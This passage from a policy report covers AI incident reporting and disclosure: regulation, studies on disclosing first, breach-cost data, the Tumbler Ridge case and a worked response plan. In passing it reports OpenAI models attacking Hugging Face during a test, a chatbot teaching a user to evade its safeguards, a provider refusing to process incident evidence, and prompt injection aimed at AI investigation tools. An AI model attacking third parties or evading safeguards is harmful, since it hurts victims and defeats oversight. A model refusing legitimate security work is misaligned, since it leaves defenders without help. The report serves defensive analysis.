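In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) used its general consumer protection powers on 14 October to demand documents about recent safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic. Curi's *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (2026) first reported the demands, and CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) also covered them. According to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026), each demand ran to more than 50 pages and covered marketing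 materials and privacy policies as well as records of security incidents. The FTC can act against companies that mislead consumers, so it may compare what the developers promised about security with what they knew. A developer may therefore have to hand over records of an incident months later, even if it lawfully told no authority at the time.

A legal non-profit has sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, alleging that the break-in violated California's computer crime law. OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit.

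### Should the duties be wider?

In August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Developers would have to monitor those models for conduct that could get past a third party's security and compromise its confidential information. The proposal would cover incidents like the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI had already disclosed, and would also bind OpenAI's competitors. It wouldn't cover the Discord group or the attacker in Mexico, because it concerns what models do in training and tests rather than what people do with them.

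Pho reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, thinks California was wrong to settle for this narrower law. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, which would have given developers 72 hours to report a wider range of incidents. A California State Assembly committee said SB 53 takes "a very light-touch approach".

The best argument for wider reporting duties is that the current ones start too late. An authority that hears only about deaths and disasters can't warn other developers about a vendor's weak logins, or notice that the same group has reached three companies' models. According to Bot Mutiny, the Commission's scientific advisers are worried that many incidents go unreported. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on SB 53, urges California to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents.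 The public still doesn't know when the Mythos access ended, and no AI law seems to have required Anthropic to tell a regulator, even in confidence.

Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in six months. Critics of wider reporting duties can argue that if it had to report every forbidden use, the authorities would learn less than they do now, because nobody could read all the reports. Soares found that the AI Office has 145 staff, of whom 38 work on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. Critics can also argue that early reports would contain mistakes and that a government database of recent intrusions would be attractive to attackers.

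A wider duty could also discourage developers from looking for incidents. A company that searches its logs thoroughly will have more to report than one that doesn't, and so will face more investigations if reports lead to them. Anthropic and OpenAI found several of their break-ins by searching old records, and lawyers might have advised against a search on that scale if each discovery had carried a penalty. Lawmakers can reduce this risk by punishing failures to report more heavily than the incidents themselves, and by keeping reports confidential, as California does.

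AEI's report defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. That is a good argument against telling developers exactly how to monitor their models, but a weak one against lowering the reporting threshold, since incident reports are a form of transparency.

A narrow extension of the reporting duty would probably be worth the added burden. The law could require developers to report any confirmed unauthorised access to a model they have withheld from the public on safety grounds, even if no one was harmed. This would have covered Mythos Preview but not the millions of ordinary accounts that break the rules. Few models are restricted in this way, so the number of reports would probably be manageable. The reporting period could start when the developer reasonably believes that unauthorised access has occurred, with an explicit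 allowance for a short investigation like the one European data protection authorities permit.

Lawmakers could also require a developer to warn any organisation it has good reason to think was attacked using its model. The argument about volume is much weaker here, because each warning would go to a different victim rather than to one small office. Some warnings would be false alarms about authorised tests, but an unnecessary email would do an organisation far less harm than a stolen password left in use.

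## What late discovery costs in credibility

Crisis advisers usually tell a company to announce bad news before somebody else does. On this view, Anthropic lost more trust when Bloomberg broke the Mythos story than it would have by publishing the same facts first. That's plausible, and experiments support it, but the effect they find is small. The evidence from real companies is harder to interpret, because the companies that outsiders expose may also have had worse news to hide.

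### Experiments on telling first

Researchers call it "stealing thunder" when someone discloses their own wrongdoing before a third party does. Trial lawyers were already discussing the tactic in the 1980s. Several researchers, including Arpan and Roskos-Ewoldsen in an early study of company crises (2005), have found that people judge wrongdoers more favourably when the wrongdoers break the news themselves.

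*Disclosure and identification information increase the benefits of stealing thunder* (Vaughan-Johnston, Guyer and colleagues, 2024) reports six experiments with 1,573 students in Canada and Spain. In the main experiment, 201 Canadian students read about a politician who publicly opposed corruption and whose team then accepted money from a banned donor. Some students read that an oversight committee had revealed this, and others that the politician had announced it himself. He returned the money in every version. On a scale from 1 to 9, the students rated his trustworthiness at 3.76 on average when the committee revealed the donation and 4.75 when he did. They also found him slightly more believable when he revealed it himself, but that difference could have been due to chance.

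Across all six experiments, speaking first correlated with trustworthiness at 0.13 and with credibility at 0.09. Who broke the news therefore explained roughly 2% of the variation in the students' ratings of trustworthiness. The pooled analysis includes experiments that the team might otherwise have left unpublished, which makes it more believable than a single striking result. But it covers only one team's work, not the whole field.

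The team also tested a version in which the politician explained that he and his staff had discovered the problem through an extensive investigation. Trust rose further. The paper reports this extra gain as 0.13 too, which would double the benefit of speaking first, but that figure is probably a mistake. The test statistic for the extra gain is only about half as large (3.6 against 7.0), and judging by the paper's other results, the correlation should be about 0.07.

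This kind of explanation could still help an AI developer, because the developer can say how it learned of a problem before it knows how many people were involved. But the politician's explanation was flattering, whereas a developer that learned of unauthorised use from a reporter has to admit that its own monitoring missed it. Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues don't expect every explanation to help, and give the example of someone who finds a fault by luck because nobody was making regular checks. The result even gives companies a reason to be vague about how they found out. In its first post about Hugging Face, OpenAI wrongly suggested that its own staff had caught the intrusion there.

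### From an invented politician to an AI company

The students read one short passage about a stranger and had nothing at stake. A bank deciding whether to keep using Claude has a contract and a security team, can read months of news coverage, and can ask Anthropic questions. It may care much more about whether Anthropic has blocked the way unauthorised users got in than about who announced the problem. The experiments also measured opinions, and a customer who thinks slightly less of a company may keep paying it.

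Readers may also suspect a company's motives. Lee (2016) found in *Weathering the crisis* that disclosing first worked when participants weren't explicitly aware that the message was meant to persuade them. People who follow AI are often reminded that companies are trying to persuade them. Sam Altman, for example, had already called Anthropic's promotion of Mythos "fear-based marketing", so some readers would probably have taken a voluntary announcement of the breach as more advertising for the model.

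Real crises provide limited evidence. Zhou and Shin, in *Does Stealing Thunder Always Work?*, compared six pairs of cases from Western and non-Western countries, each pair matching a company that spoke first with one that didn't. They concluded that speaking first may not work the same way everywhere. Six pairs are too few to estimate an effect, and the companies in each pair presumably differed in other ways.

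The accusation in the experiments was also fairly certain. Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues suggest that denial may work better, at least for a while, when the accusation is weak. Even then, denial is risky for an AI developer, because the reporter may have better evidence than they have shown. Bloomberg's source could demonstrate Mythos live, so Bloomberg could have refuted a denial from Anthropic by describing the demonstration.

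The effect probably runs in the same direction for AI companies, since people have an obvious reason to think better of someone who owns up, but there's no good basis for assuming it's the same size.

### Share prices after cyberattacks

Amir, Levi and Livne (2018), in *Do firms underreport information on cyber-attacks?*, studied 276 attacks on 156 listed American companies between 2010 and 2015. They measured how each company's share price moved relative to the whole market, starting the day before investors learned of the attack.

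| How investors learned of the attack | Attacks | Average change after 3 trading days | After 30 trading days |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company disclosed it first, or at the same time as an outsider found it | 143 | −0.33% | −0.72% |
| The company knew for at least two days and said nothing, then an outsider revealed it | 47 | −1.47% | −3.56% |
| An outsider revealed it and the company treated it as immaterial | 86 | +0.27% | +0.95% |

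Only the falls in the second row were statistically significant. At first sight, the companies that kept quiet and were caught lost about five times as much as those that came forward.

However, the attacks that companies hid scored somewhat higher on an index of severity than those they disclosed. In the few cases where companies estimated the damage, it averaged 1.8% of their market value for hidden attacks and 0.6% for disclosed ones. Companies that hid attacks had also reported far more weaknesses in their financial controls. Investors who sold after a hidden attack was revealed may have been reacting to the damage, or to signs of bad management, more than to the concealment.

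Amir and colleagues tried to separate these explanations. When they adjusted for severity and for differences between the companies, the gap over 30 trading days shrank only from 2.8 percentage points to about 2.4. Their severity index was too crude to capture everything that made one attack worse than another, so they also compared companies incorporated in states with different laws. Companies hid 12% of attacks where the law required them to notify the state's attorney general of certain breaches, and 19% elsewhere. A comparison based on this legal difference should have shown an effect if silence itself lowered share prices. It showed none, and they concluded that withholding has no negative effect of its own.

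That conclusion is too strong. Taken literally, their three-day estimate implies that hiding an attack raises a company's share price by about 20%, which is not believable. The two groups of states differed too little for the method to give a precise answer, so it can neither confirm nor rule out a moderate penalty for silence.

*The Effect of Data Breaches on Shareholder Wealth* found worse market reactions for companies that were less forthcoming about the details of a breach. This finding has the same difficulty. Investors may dislike evasiveness, or they may be reacting to more serious breaches, since companies with the worst details have the most reason to leave them out.

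Outsiders revealed all 86 attacks in the last row of the table, and share prices didn't fall. In 30 of them, the company never responded. These were milder attacks on larger companies, so the result doesn't mean that exposure is harmless. But it is evidence against the idea that investors punish a company simply because somebody else broke the news.

### What IBM's cost figures measure

IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025) groups breaches by who identified them. The "benign third parties" in its table include security researchers, police and consultants.

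| Who identified the breach | Share of breaches | Average cost | Average days to identify | Average days to contain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The organisation's own team and tools | 50% | $4.18 million | 172 | 52 |
| A benign third party | 31% | $4.43 million | 190 | 63 |
| The attacker | 19% | $5.08 million | 183 | 75 |

Breaches identified by helpful outsiders cost about 6% more than those a company found itself. Much of this modest difference may come from how long the breaches lasted. Outsiders found them 18 days later on average, and companies then took 11 days longer to contain them. SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026), a summary of the newest edition, puts the average cost at $5.65 million for breaches that lasted more than 200 days and $4.32 million for shorter ones.

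The kind of breach probably matters as well. In the 2025 figures, attacks through a vendor or supplier cost $4.91 million and took 267 days to identify and contain, longer than any other kind. A company's own staff may be especially likely to miss an intruder who comes in through a trusted supplier. If so, outsiders would find more of the expensive breaches, which would make discovery by outsiders look more expensive than it is.

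IBM's totals combine lost business with the costs of investigating a breach, responding to it and notifying people, so they don't measure trust. Lost business, which covers customers who leave, damage to reputation and system downtime, averaged $1.38 million across all breaches, but IBM gives only total costs when it compares breaches by who identified them. A late report from an outsider could therefore raise a developer's costs without losing it any customers.

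### Not knowing and not telling

A company can be slow to discover a problem, slow to disclose it, or both. The usual claim about lost trust doesn't distinguish late discovery from late disclosure, and the studies above measure different things.

IBM compares breaches by how companies discovered them, regardless of what the companies later told the public. Amir and colleagues' second group contains only companies that knew about an attack and kept quiet. A company that learned of an attack from a newspaper and admitted it the same day would probably fall into their first group, whose share prices barely moved. If Anthropic first heard of the Discord group from Bloomberg, its April response is closer to that case than to a cover-up.

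The stealing-thunder experiments don't separate hiding a problem from failing to notice it. When the committee exposed the politician's donation, the students couldn't tell which he had done, as Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues acknowledge. Some probably assumed he had hidden it.

Slow discovery gives people reason to doubt a developer's monitoring, while slow disclosure gives them reason to doubt what it says. Doubt about what a company says is harder to repair, because the company has to repair it with more statements. OpenAI's handling of the Medicare break-in gave Australians reason to doubt both its monitoring and its statements.

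A developer can show whether it was unaware of a problem or kept quiet about it by publishing the date it found out. Without that date, readers have to guess, like the students in the experiments. Anthropic hasn't said when it first heard of the Mythos access, so it gets no credit for responding quickly, though it may well have done so.

### Tumbler Ridge: a banned account and no call to the police

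The most serious dispute over late disclosure concerns a shooting in Canada. In June 2025, OpenAI's safety team flagged a ChatGPT user's conversations about gun violence, and the company closed the account without telling the police. On 10 February 2026, the 18-year-old user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. Five of the victims were students at the local secondary school. The public learned of OpenAI's earlier decision from the press.

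The table relies mainly on The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order* (2026).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2025 | OpenAI closes the account and doesn't notify the police |
| 10 February 2026 | The shooting |
| Later in February | After press reports link ChatGPT to the killings, the province's privacy commissioner asks OpenAI for information |
| June | The commissioner opens an investigation, having not received the information |
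| September | The commissioner orders OpenAI to produce it. On the 21st, the province sues OpenAI |
| October | The commissioner's office says OpenAI has asked a court to review the order |

OpenAI spotted the June conversations about eight months before the attack, so it didn't discover them late. It closed her account, but told Canadian officials in late February 2026 that she had got round the ban with a second one, which it found only after the attack. Her access to ChatGPT was also only part of the danger, and OpenAI could address the rest only by telling someone who was able to act on it.

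Whether OpenAI should have called the police is harder to judge than the outcome suggests. Developers close enormous numbers of accounts, and most people who write about violence never commit any. A company that reported all of them would send police to the homes of novelists and frightened teenagers. The province's accusation is narrower. According to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), which relays the Guardian's reporting, the province alleges that members of the safety team recommended contacting the police, and that Altman and other leaders overruled them. The allegation relies on whistleblowers who spoke to the Wall Street Journal, and no court has tested it yet. If it's true, the risk of false alarms is a much weaker argument against reporting, because staff had read these conversations and judged them serious enough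 to report.

OpenAI's conduct after the attack is easier to criticise. The commissioner asked for its policies and for details of the user's interactions with ChatGPT. That request led to an investigation, then an order, and now a court case. Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*, reports that British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, made the same complaint when she announced the province's lawsuit.

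Within days, a journalist had published some of the conversations. The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) describes Sharma's reaction to an article about conversations in which ChatGPT allegedly discussed how effective a shotgun would be in a classroom. *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises 'serious questions' about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) reports that the journalist was still waiting for answers from the company and had also learned that the chatbot taught the user how to get around its safeguards. OpenAI may have had legal reasons to withhold the records, including the privacy of other people mentioned in the chats and the lawsuits it faced from victims' families. But a regulator can receive records in confidence, and by holding out, OpenAI let a reporter choose which conversations the public would read first.

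The policy changes that followed are poorly documented. Altman apologised publicly and OpenAI promised safety reforms, but the province's lawsuit alleges that OpenAI never delivered them, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026). OpenAI could answer much of this allegation by publishing the rules its staff used in June 2025 and use now for deciding when to call the police, along with the number of cases they have referred under each. The province wants a court to order changes in how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence.

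Tumbler Ridge is weak evidence of how much silence damages trust. Eight people died, and the public would have been angry with OpenAI even if it had disclosed everything on the first day. The sequence of official steps is slightly better evidence, because the commissioner's investigation and order both followed OpenAI's failure to provide information.

### What anyone has measured at AI companies

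No published survey seems to have measured trust in Anthropic before and after the Mythos story, or in OpenAI before and after the Hugging Face attack. Neither company appears to have reported losing customers over these incidents. Anthropic had no listed shares in April, so there is no share price to examine. The available evidence is commentary, such as The Verge's description of the Mythos breach as humiliating, and it shows only what some writers thought.

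Complaints from business customers can evidently influence a developer, since they got Anthropic to change its 30-day retention rule, but those customers were objecting to too much monitoring.

Official action is better documented, and the incidents of summer 2026 allow a rough comparison. A victim publicly reported the attack by OpenAI's models before OpenAI knew about it, whereas Anthropic found its incidents by searching its own records and announced them. Announcing them itself didn't spare Anthropic scrutiny, as American and European regulators later questioned both companies and members of Congress pressed Anthropic for answers.

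Speaking first may still have helped Anthropic. OpenAI also faced a subpoena from Alabama's attorney general and a lawsuit over the attack, though its models had arguably done more damage. Anthropic began its search only after OpenAI's disclosure, when other developers had good reason to expect questions, so its case isn't a pure example of volunteering bad news. A comparison of two companies that differ in so many ways can't establish how much speaking first helps.

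### Should a dangerous model mean harsher judgement?

Anthropic had said that Mythos was too dangerous to release to the public, and critics judged the company by that claim. Some evidence suggests that high expectations make a failure more damaging. Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali (2025), in *The Dynamics of Stock Market Responses Following the Cyber-Attacks News*, found that investors reacted more negatively to cyberattacks on companies from which society expects more data privacy. Protecting privacy isn't the same as controlling a dangerous model, but the reasoning is similar, since people are more disappointed when a company fails at something they relied on it to do well.

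A company with high standards to live up to can probably still gain by speaking first. In some of their experiments, Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues replaced the politician, who had broken his own stated principles, with a doctor whose patient had suffered after poor care. The students trusted the doctor more, which may just reflect what people think of politicians, but there was no detectable difference in how much the two benefited from confessing first.

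It's fair to judge a lapse with Mythos more harshly than a lapse with an ordinary chatbot, because more could have gone wrong. But that greater risk comes from what the model can do, and it would be the same if Anthropic had kept quiet about those capabilities. A rival that released an equally capable model without any warning, and with equally weak controls at its vendors, would deserve at least as much criticism. If critics are harshest towards the company that gave the warning, developers will learn not to give warnings.

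The same worry applies to disclosing incidents. *How to tell the crisis*, a study of companies that reveal their own violations, notes well-established tensions between a company's lawyers and its crisis team. The crisis team wants quick and full disclosure, but companies often hesitate because they fear the legal consequences. For example, OpenAI disclosed in its technical report that staff had let the hacking test continue after the first alert in June, and anyone suing the company can now quote that.

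Ordinary companies seem to have been punished only mildly for disclosing attacks themselves. Their share prices barely moved on average, although they tended to disclose the less serious attacks. Amir and colleagues also point out that lawsuits follow almost every data breach, whether the company or somebody else announces it, so staying silent protects a company from litigation only if nobody ever finds out.

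Often no outsider exposes a hidden attack, so a company may benefit from staying silent. Suppose it cared only about its share price and treated the averages in the first table as the cost of each choice. Disclosing an attack would cost it 0.72%. Silence would cost 3.56% if an outsider exposed the attack and nothing otherwise, so silence would be cheaper whenever the chance of exposure was below about 20%. This calculation is crude because the hidden attacks were worse to begin with. But Amir and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by a different method. They estimate that managers disclose an attack only when investors already see about a 40% chance that one has happened.

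Appeals to reputation are unlikely to persuade a developer that expects to keep its secret. Journalists and security firms make exposure more likely, which gives developers more reason to disclose even the incidents that these outsiders never find. One developer's openness can also put pressure on its competitors. Once Congressman Casar could point to OpenAI's technical report, Anthropic could no longer easily argue that no developer publishes such information.

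## The response step by step, from the first call to the final report

A developer can decide in advance what to do in the hours after an outsider calls to report unauthorised use. Published guidance covers many of the steps, but most of it is about companies whose own systems detected the problem, so it helps less when the caller knows more than the developer does.

### What the guidance covers

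The standard American guide to handling security incidents is SP 800-61, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its third revision, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), defines an incident broadly enough to include a violation of acceptable-use policies. A paying customer who uses a model to attack a government would therefore cause an incident, even if nobody has broken into the developer's systems. The earlier edition had more detailed instructions, which the team dropped because procedures now vary too much and change too quickly for one document. The third revision sets no deadlines in hours for the steps below.

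CISA's AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook, from January 2025, has the narrower purpose of helping companies share information about AI security incidents with the government and each other. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) quotes the playbook's definition of an incident, which covers threats to an AI system, to other systems that it enables or creates, and to the information they hold. Strangers using a contractor's login might fit this definition. The attack in Mexico fits it poorly because it threatened other people's computers but left Claude's own security intact.

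Raunak and Cihon, who work at NIST, propose separate recommendations for attacks on AI and for harm from its misuse or malfunction. The division makes sense for planning, but a developer that has just taken a reporter's call may not know which kind of incident it is facing. The same screenshot could show a stranger using a stolen login or a customer breaking the rules.

The *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) is more specific to AI. It comes from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry project of the standards consortium OASIS Open. The framework assigns roles, lists what to log and recommends channels for user complaints and vendor alerts.

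The newest official document is NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (October 2026). (NIST now uses "super intelligence" where its earlier documents used "AI".) One of the document's ten voluntary practices includes a channel for affected third parties to report incidents. Hugging Face could have used such a channel in July. But the practices concern AI agents that take significant actions nobody instructed them to take, so they don't cover people who misuse a model.

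Existing guidance assumes in several places that a company will discover incidents itself. None of the coalition's six sample playbooks has a title that refers to an outside report. The coalition also recommends reviewing the timeline "from detection through resolution", which would leave out the detection gap. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a presentation by the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), an association of AI developers, defines response as what happens once somebody has identified an incident. A developer that receives an outside report still has to find out whether there is an incident.

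Better guidance is coming slowly. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin from 2 November, lists an update to SP 800-61 and new resources for model developers as future work. Nelson (2026), in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, left open what advice would suit an incident in which only the attacker uses AI.

Sean McGregor, who runs the AI Incident Database, argues that it is a security incident when a hosted model serves a request it isn't supposed to serve. On that view, a developer can use its ordinary security procedures to handle misuse. The coalition recommends quarterly exercises, and at least one a year could start with a phone call from a reporter.

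### A call at 10 a.m.

In a new example, a reporter phones Alder, the invented developer, at 10 a.m. on Tuesday 8 June. The reporter says that strangers have been using a model Alder has withheld from the public because it is good at hacking. The reporter has screenshots from a source whose identity they have promised to protect. The source says the use began around 29 April. The story will appear at 6 p.m.

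| Step | Suggested limit | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Pass the call to the security team and name a lead | 30 minutes after the call | Judgement |
| Stop the automatic deletion of relevant logs | 1 hour after the call | Judgement |
| Check the reporter's details against the logs | 3 hours after the call | Judgement |
| Cut off the access | At once after a match, or after watching for at most 2 hours | Judgement |
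| Obtain the vendor's records | Request within 1 hour of a match, delivery within 24 | Judgement |
| Search for other users of the route | First pass in 24 hours, full search in 7 days | Judgement |
| Warn victims | 24 hours after finding good evidence of an attack | Judgement |
| Notify authorities | Whatever the law or a contract requires | Law |
| Make a first statement | Before the reporter's deadline | Judgement |
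| Publish updates | The next day, then weekly | Judgement |
| Hold an internal review | 1–2 weeks after resolving the incident | Coalition for Secure AI |
| Publish a final report | 45 days after the first statement | Judgement |

Only the limit for the internal review comes from the guidance. The limits marked "judgement" are estimates of how quickly a prepared company could complete each step, based partly on how long the steps took in real cases. A small developer might need longer for the full search, but it should be able to stop deleting its logs within an hour.

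### The first hour

The reporter will probably ring the press office. The press officer should write down the exact time of the call, the claim, the reporter's deadline and a number to call back, and then phone the on-call security engineer. The exact time matters because a legal deadline may run from it.

Nelson and colleagues recommend that companies monitor reports from third parties carefully and take them seriously. Their main example is someone who complains that one of the company's systems is attacking their own. They discuss journalists separately, as people the company may need to inform. A journalist who calls with screenshots belongs in both groups. If the press office handles the call only as a request for comment, Alder's engineers may learn the details from the published story.

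Well-known companies get many calls that turn out to be false alarms, and engineers who investigate all of them have less time for real alerts. The press officer can filter out some by asking what evidence the caller has seen. For the rest, a first check takes one engineer an hour or two, which is a small loss compared with missing a real case.

By 10.30, Alder should have one person in charge. Nelson and colleagues only suggest considering this, but the Coalition for Secure AI makes an incident commander accountable for declaring an incident and for taking a model offline. Alder's lead needs the power to disable a login without asking the sales team. OpenAI now plans something similar, giving someone clear authority to pause its tests. The lead shouldn't manage a contractor who might be involved, because they would be investigating their own arrangements.

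A lead who can suspend logins could shut out a paying customer because of a forged screenshot. Alder can limit this risk by letting the lead suspend a login for up to a day and requiring an executive's approval for anything longer.

The lead's first order should be to stop deleting the restricted model's logs. Alder keeps them for 30 days, so the oldest ones date from 9 May, and it loses another day's records every midnight. Alder should do this before anyone checks the reporter's claim, because it can resume deletion later but can't recover deleted logs.

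The main objection to holding logs is privacy, because Alder has promised its customers that it will delete their prompts, and most of those customers have done nothing wrong. It should therefore hold only the logs for the restricted model, let very few people open them, and delete the extra copies if the claim turns out to be false. Contracts also need to allow for such a hold in advance.

From this point the team should record its own decisions and when it made them. Nelson and colleagues recommend protecting the integrity of both these records and the evidence, and considering whether a prosecutor may need the evidence later. Alder can also use the records to write its public account, when people no longer remember exactly when they disabled the login.

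### Checking the screenshots without exposing the source

To give Alder something to search for, the lead can ask the reporter for the model's name as it appeared on the screen, rough dates, and about ten consecutive words from one of the model's replies. Ten words from the middle of a long reply will usually match only one conversation. A complete screenshot would be convenient, but it might show an account name, a clock or a distinctive way of writing prompts, any of which could identify the source. The reporter should preferably pick a reply that the whole group has seen, since any member could have passed it on.

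This only partly protects the source. Once Alder finds the conversation, its logs will show the login, the network address and the time. If the source typed the prompt, those details may identify them. Alder can't honestly promise not to learn who its unauthorised users are, because it has to know that to close the route.

Alder can promise not to use the reporter's material to identify the source, and to show it only to the two engineers doing the search. It should also warn the reporter that the wider investigation may identify the source anyway. If the reporter refuses these terms, as some reasonably will, the engineers can search for unusual use of the restricted model on the dates the reporter is willing to give, but this takes longer and may find nothing.

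Alder shouldn't ask for a live demonstration, even though Bloomberg got one from its source. That would invite another unauthorised session, whose timing would identify the source.

The coalition's list of what to log suits this search well. It includes the time, the account, the text of the prompt and reply, the model's version, and an identifier that connects the requests in one session. To check a screenshot, Alder has to find the original reply. Giving the model the same prompt again wouldn't work because, as the coalition notes, a model generally won't produce exactly the same output twice.

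The engineers may want an AI model to help them read the strangers' prompts. The coalition warns that attackers can target AI tools used in an investigation, for example by hiding instructions in the text the tool will read, so Alder should run such a tool in isolation. Alder should also arrange access beforehand to a model that won't refuse the work. In its readiness self-check, SANS, a security training organisation, asks what a team would do if its model provider refused its evidence during an incident, as happened to Hugging Face in July.

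At 11.40 a.m., Alder's engineers find the ten words in a session from 2 June. The login belongs to Birch, a contractor that tests the model, and several of Birch's staff share it.

If the engineers had found nothing, the reporter could still have been right. The conversation might be older than 9 May, or a cloud company might hold the text. Alder should then tell the reporter that it hasn't been able to match the details, and explain which dates and systems it searched. It shouldn't call the screenshots fake unless it has positive evidence of forgery.

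### Cut off the access or watch?

Disabling the login stops the strangers, but it also warns them. If they have another way in, they may switch to it before Alder finds it. Watching them for a while first might show Alder how many there are and what other accounts they use.

Nelson and colleagues recommend weighing a quick recovery against the benefits of observing an attacker. They describe moving the attacker to a sandbox, an isolated system where staff can watch what the attacker does, but advise consulting lawyers first and warn that the attacker could break into more systems during the delay. Brennen's *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (2026) lists "surveillance vs. interdiction" among nine topics that a company's policy should cover. Brennen, who works at the technology investor In-Q-Tel, also wants every AI system to have a short-term containment plan before release, because understanding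 what went wrong can take weeks. Saul (2026), who leads the AWS team that helps customers with security incidents, recommends working out beforehand what a company can isolate without breaking its service, and what the consequences of doing nothing would be.

An AI developer with good logs has less reason than most companies to watch an intruder before cutting off access. An intruder on an office network may have left few traces of what they did last week, so watching them today may be the only way to learn their methods. Alder already has 30 days of the strangers' prompts. Suppose there's a 30% chance that they have a second route, and that two hours of watching would reveal such a route half the time. Watching then has a 15% chance of revealing a second route, and the old logs might have revealed it anyway. Meanwhile, Alder would knowingly let strangers use a hacking model for two more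 hours.

Letting the unauthorised use continue while watching it makes more sense when the developer doesn't store prompts and the model is ordinary. Even then, someone should read the requests as they arrive and be able to cut off access within a minute. Permiso left its decoy key working for six weeks, and by the end strangers were sending tens of thousands of requests. A company that knows about the use and lets it continue will also have trouble explaining any harm that follows.

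While it watches the strangers, Alder could also send their requests to a weaker public model. This would remove most of the danger, although experienced users might notice the difference after a few replies.

A sensible rule is to cut off access at once if the developer has restricted the model on safety grounds, if the prompts show an attack, or if nobody can read the requests live. In other cases, two hours is probably long enough to leave access open. Alder's model is restricted, so the lead disables the login at 12.10 p.m. The strangers would have learned of the discovery at six o'clock in any case.

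Alder disables the entire Birch login, which interrupts the genuine testers' work. If it tried to block only the strangers' devices and only one member of the group lost access two hours after the reporter's call, members might guess who had talked. Birch's testers can return when each has their own login.

### The vendor's records and other users

To find out who used the login, Alder needs Birch's sign-in records and its list of staff who knew the password. At 12.30 p.m., Alder's lead phones Birch's head of security and asks Birch to immediately stop deleting the relevant records and to send them within 24 hours. The lead shouldn't call the head of the testing team first, because someone on that team may have shared the login.

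Birch could lose its contract over this, so it has a reason to play down what happened. Alder should ask for the original records as well as Birch's explanation of them. Birch may reply that the records contain private information about its employees. That's a fair reason not to hand over a month of everyone's internet traffic, but a weak one for withholding records of sign-ins to Alder's own model.

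The argument is much easier to settle before an incident. Nelson and colleagues recommend that suppliers' contracts cover incident disclosure and information sharing. Without such a clause, Birch's lawyers could easily spend a week deciding what they may send.

Meanwhile, Alder needs to find out whether anyone else got in the same way. Nelson and colleagues warn that a company that skips this search, or does it superficially, may underestimate the incident and let it continue elsewhere. Alder should check Birch's other logins, the shared logins of its other contractors, and any account that connected from the strangers' network addresses or requested the restricted model without having been assigned to it.

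Most of the people in this search will be innocent, so Alder can begin with account records and network addresses, and read prompts only where those look suspicious. It can do this first pass in a day, but a first pass may not be enough. Anthropic's first search of its test records, in July, missed a break-in. The full search should take no more than a week and use a different method from the first pass, since repeating a method tends to repeat its mistakes.

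### Warning victims, partners and authorities

If the prompts show an attack on a particular organisation, Alder should warn it within 24 hours so that it can change its passwords and look for an intruder. Alder should phone the organisation's security team, or the national cyber security agency if it can't reach anyone there. OpenAI's email to Services Australia sat for 35 hours in an inbox for public tips.

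An early warning may be wrong. The strangers may have invented the target, or the target may have hired them to test its defences. FMF warns against reporting timelines that leave no room for thorough analysis. That is a good reason not to demand a complete report to a regulator within a day, but a weaker reason not to send a short warning that gives the times, the network addresses and the apparent method, and makes clear that Alder hasn't confirmed the attack.

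Alder should send a different message to its partners, the other organisations with access to the restricted model, asking them to check who is using their logins. They can do this without knowing Birch's name. If the prompts mention another company's model, Alder should tell that company too, because it may be able to see the rest of the campaign.

Nelson and colleagues recommend that the company choose in advance who will contact the police and regulators, and follow criteria in its response plan. Alder's lawyers should start checking the legal deadlines on the first afternoon. Even if no law requires a report, Alder could tell CISA voluntarily, which is what the 2025 playbook is for. A voluntary report might draw Alder into an avoidable inquiry, but that risk seems acceptable for a model withheld on safety grounds, since the agency may know of other developers with the same contractor.

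### When "we have no evidence of harm" informs

By 4.30 p.m., Alder has run automated checks on every request from the Birch login since 9 May and found no attempt to attack a computer. It wants to tell the public that it has no evidence of harm. How informative that statement is depends on how likely the checks were to find harm if there had been any. SANS similarly asks security teams whether they could prove that nobody had tampered with their files, or could only say that they had found no evidence of tampering.

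Let p be the chance of harm before the search, and d the chance that the search would find the harm if it had happened. A search can come back empty in two ways. Either there was harm and the search missed it, which has probability p(1 − d), or there was no harm, which has probability 1 − p. The chance that there was harm, given an empty search, is the first as a share of both:

p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + (1 − p))

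The formula assumes that the search never reports harm that didn't happen. The table shows the result for several values.

| Chance of harm before the search | After an empty search with d = 0.2 | With d = 0.6 | With d = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.29 | 0.05 |
| 0.9 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.31 |

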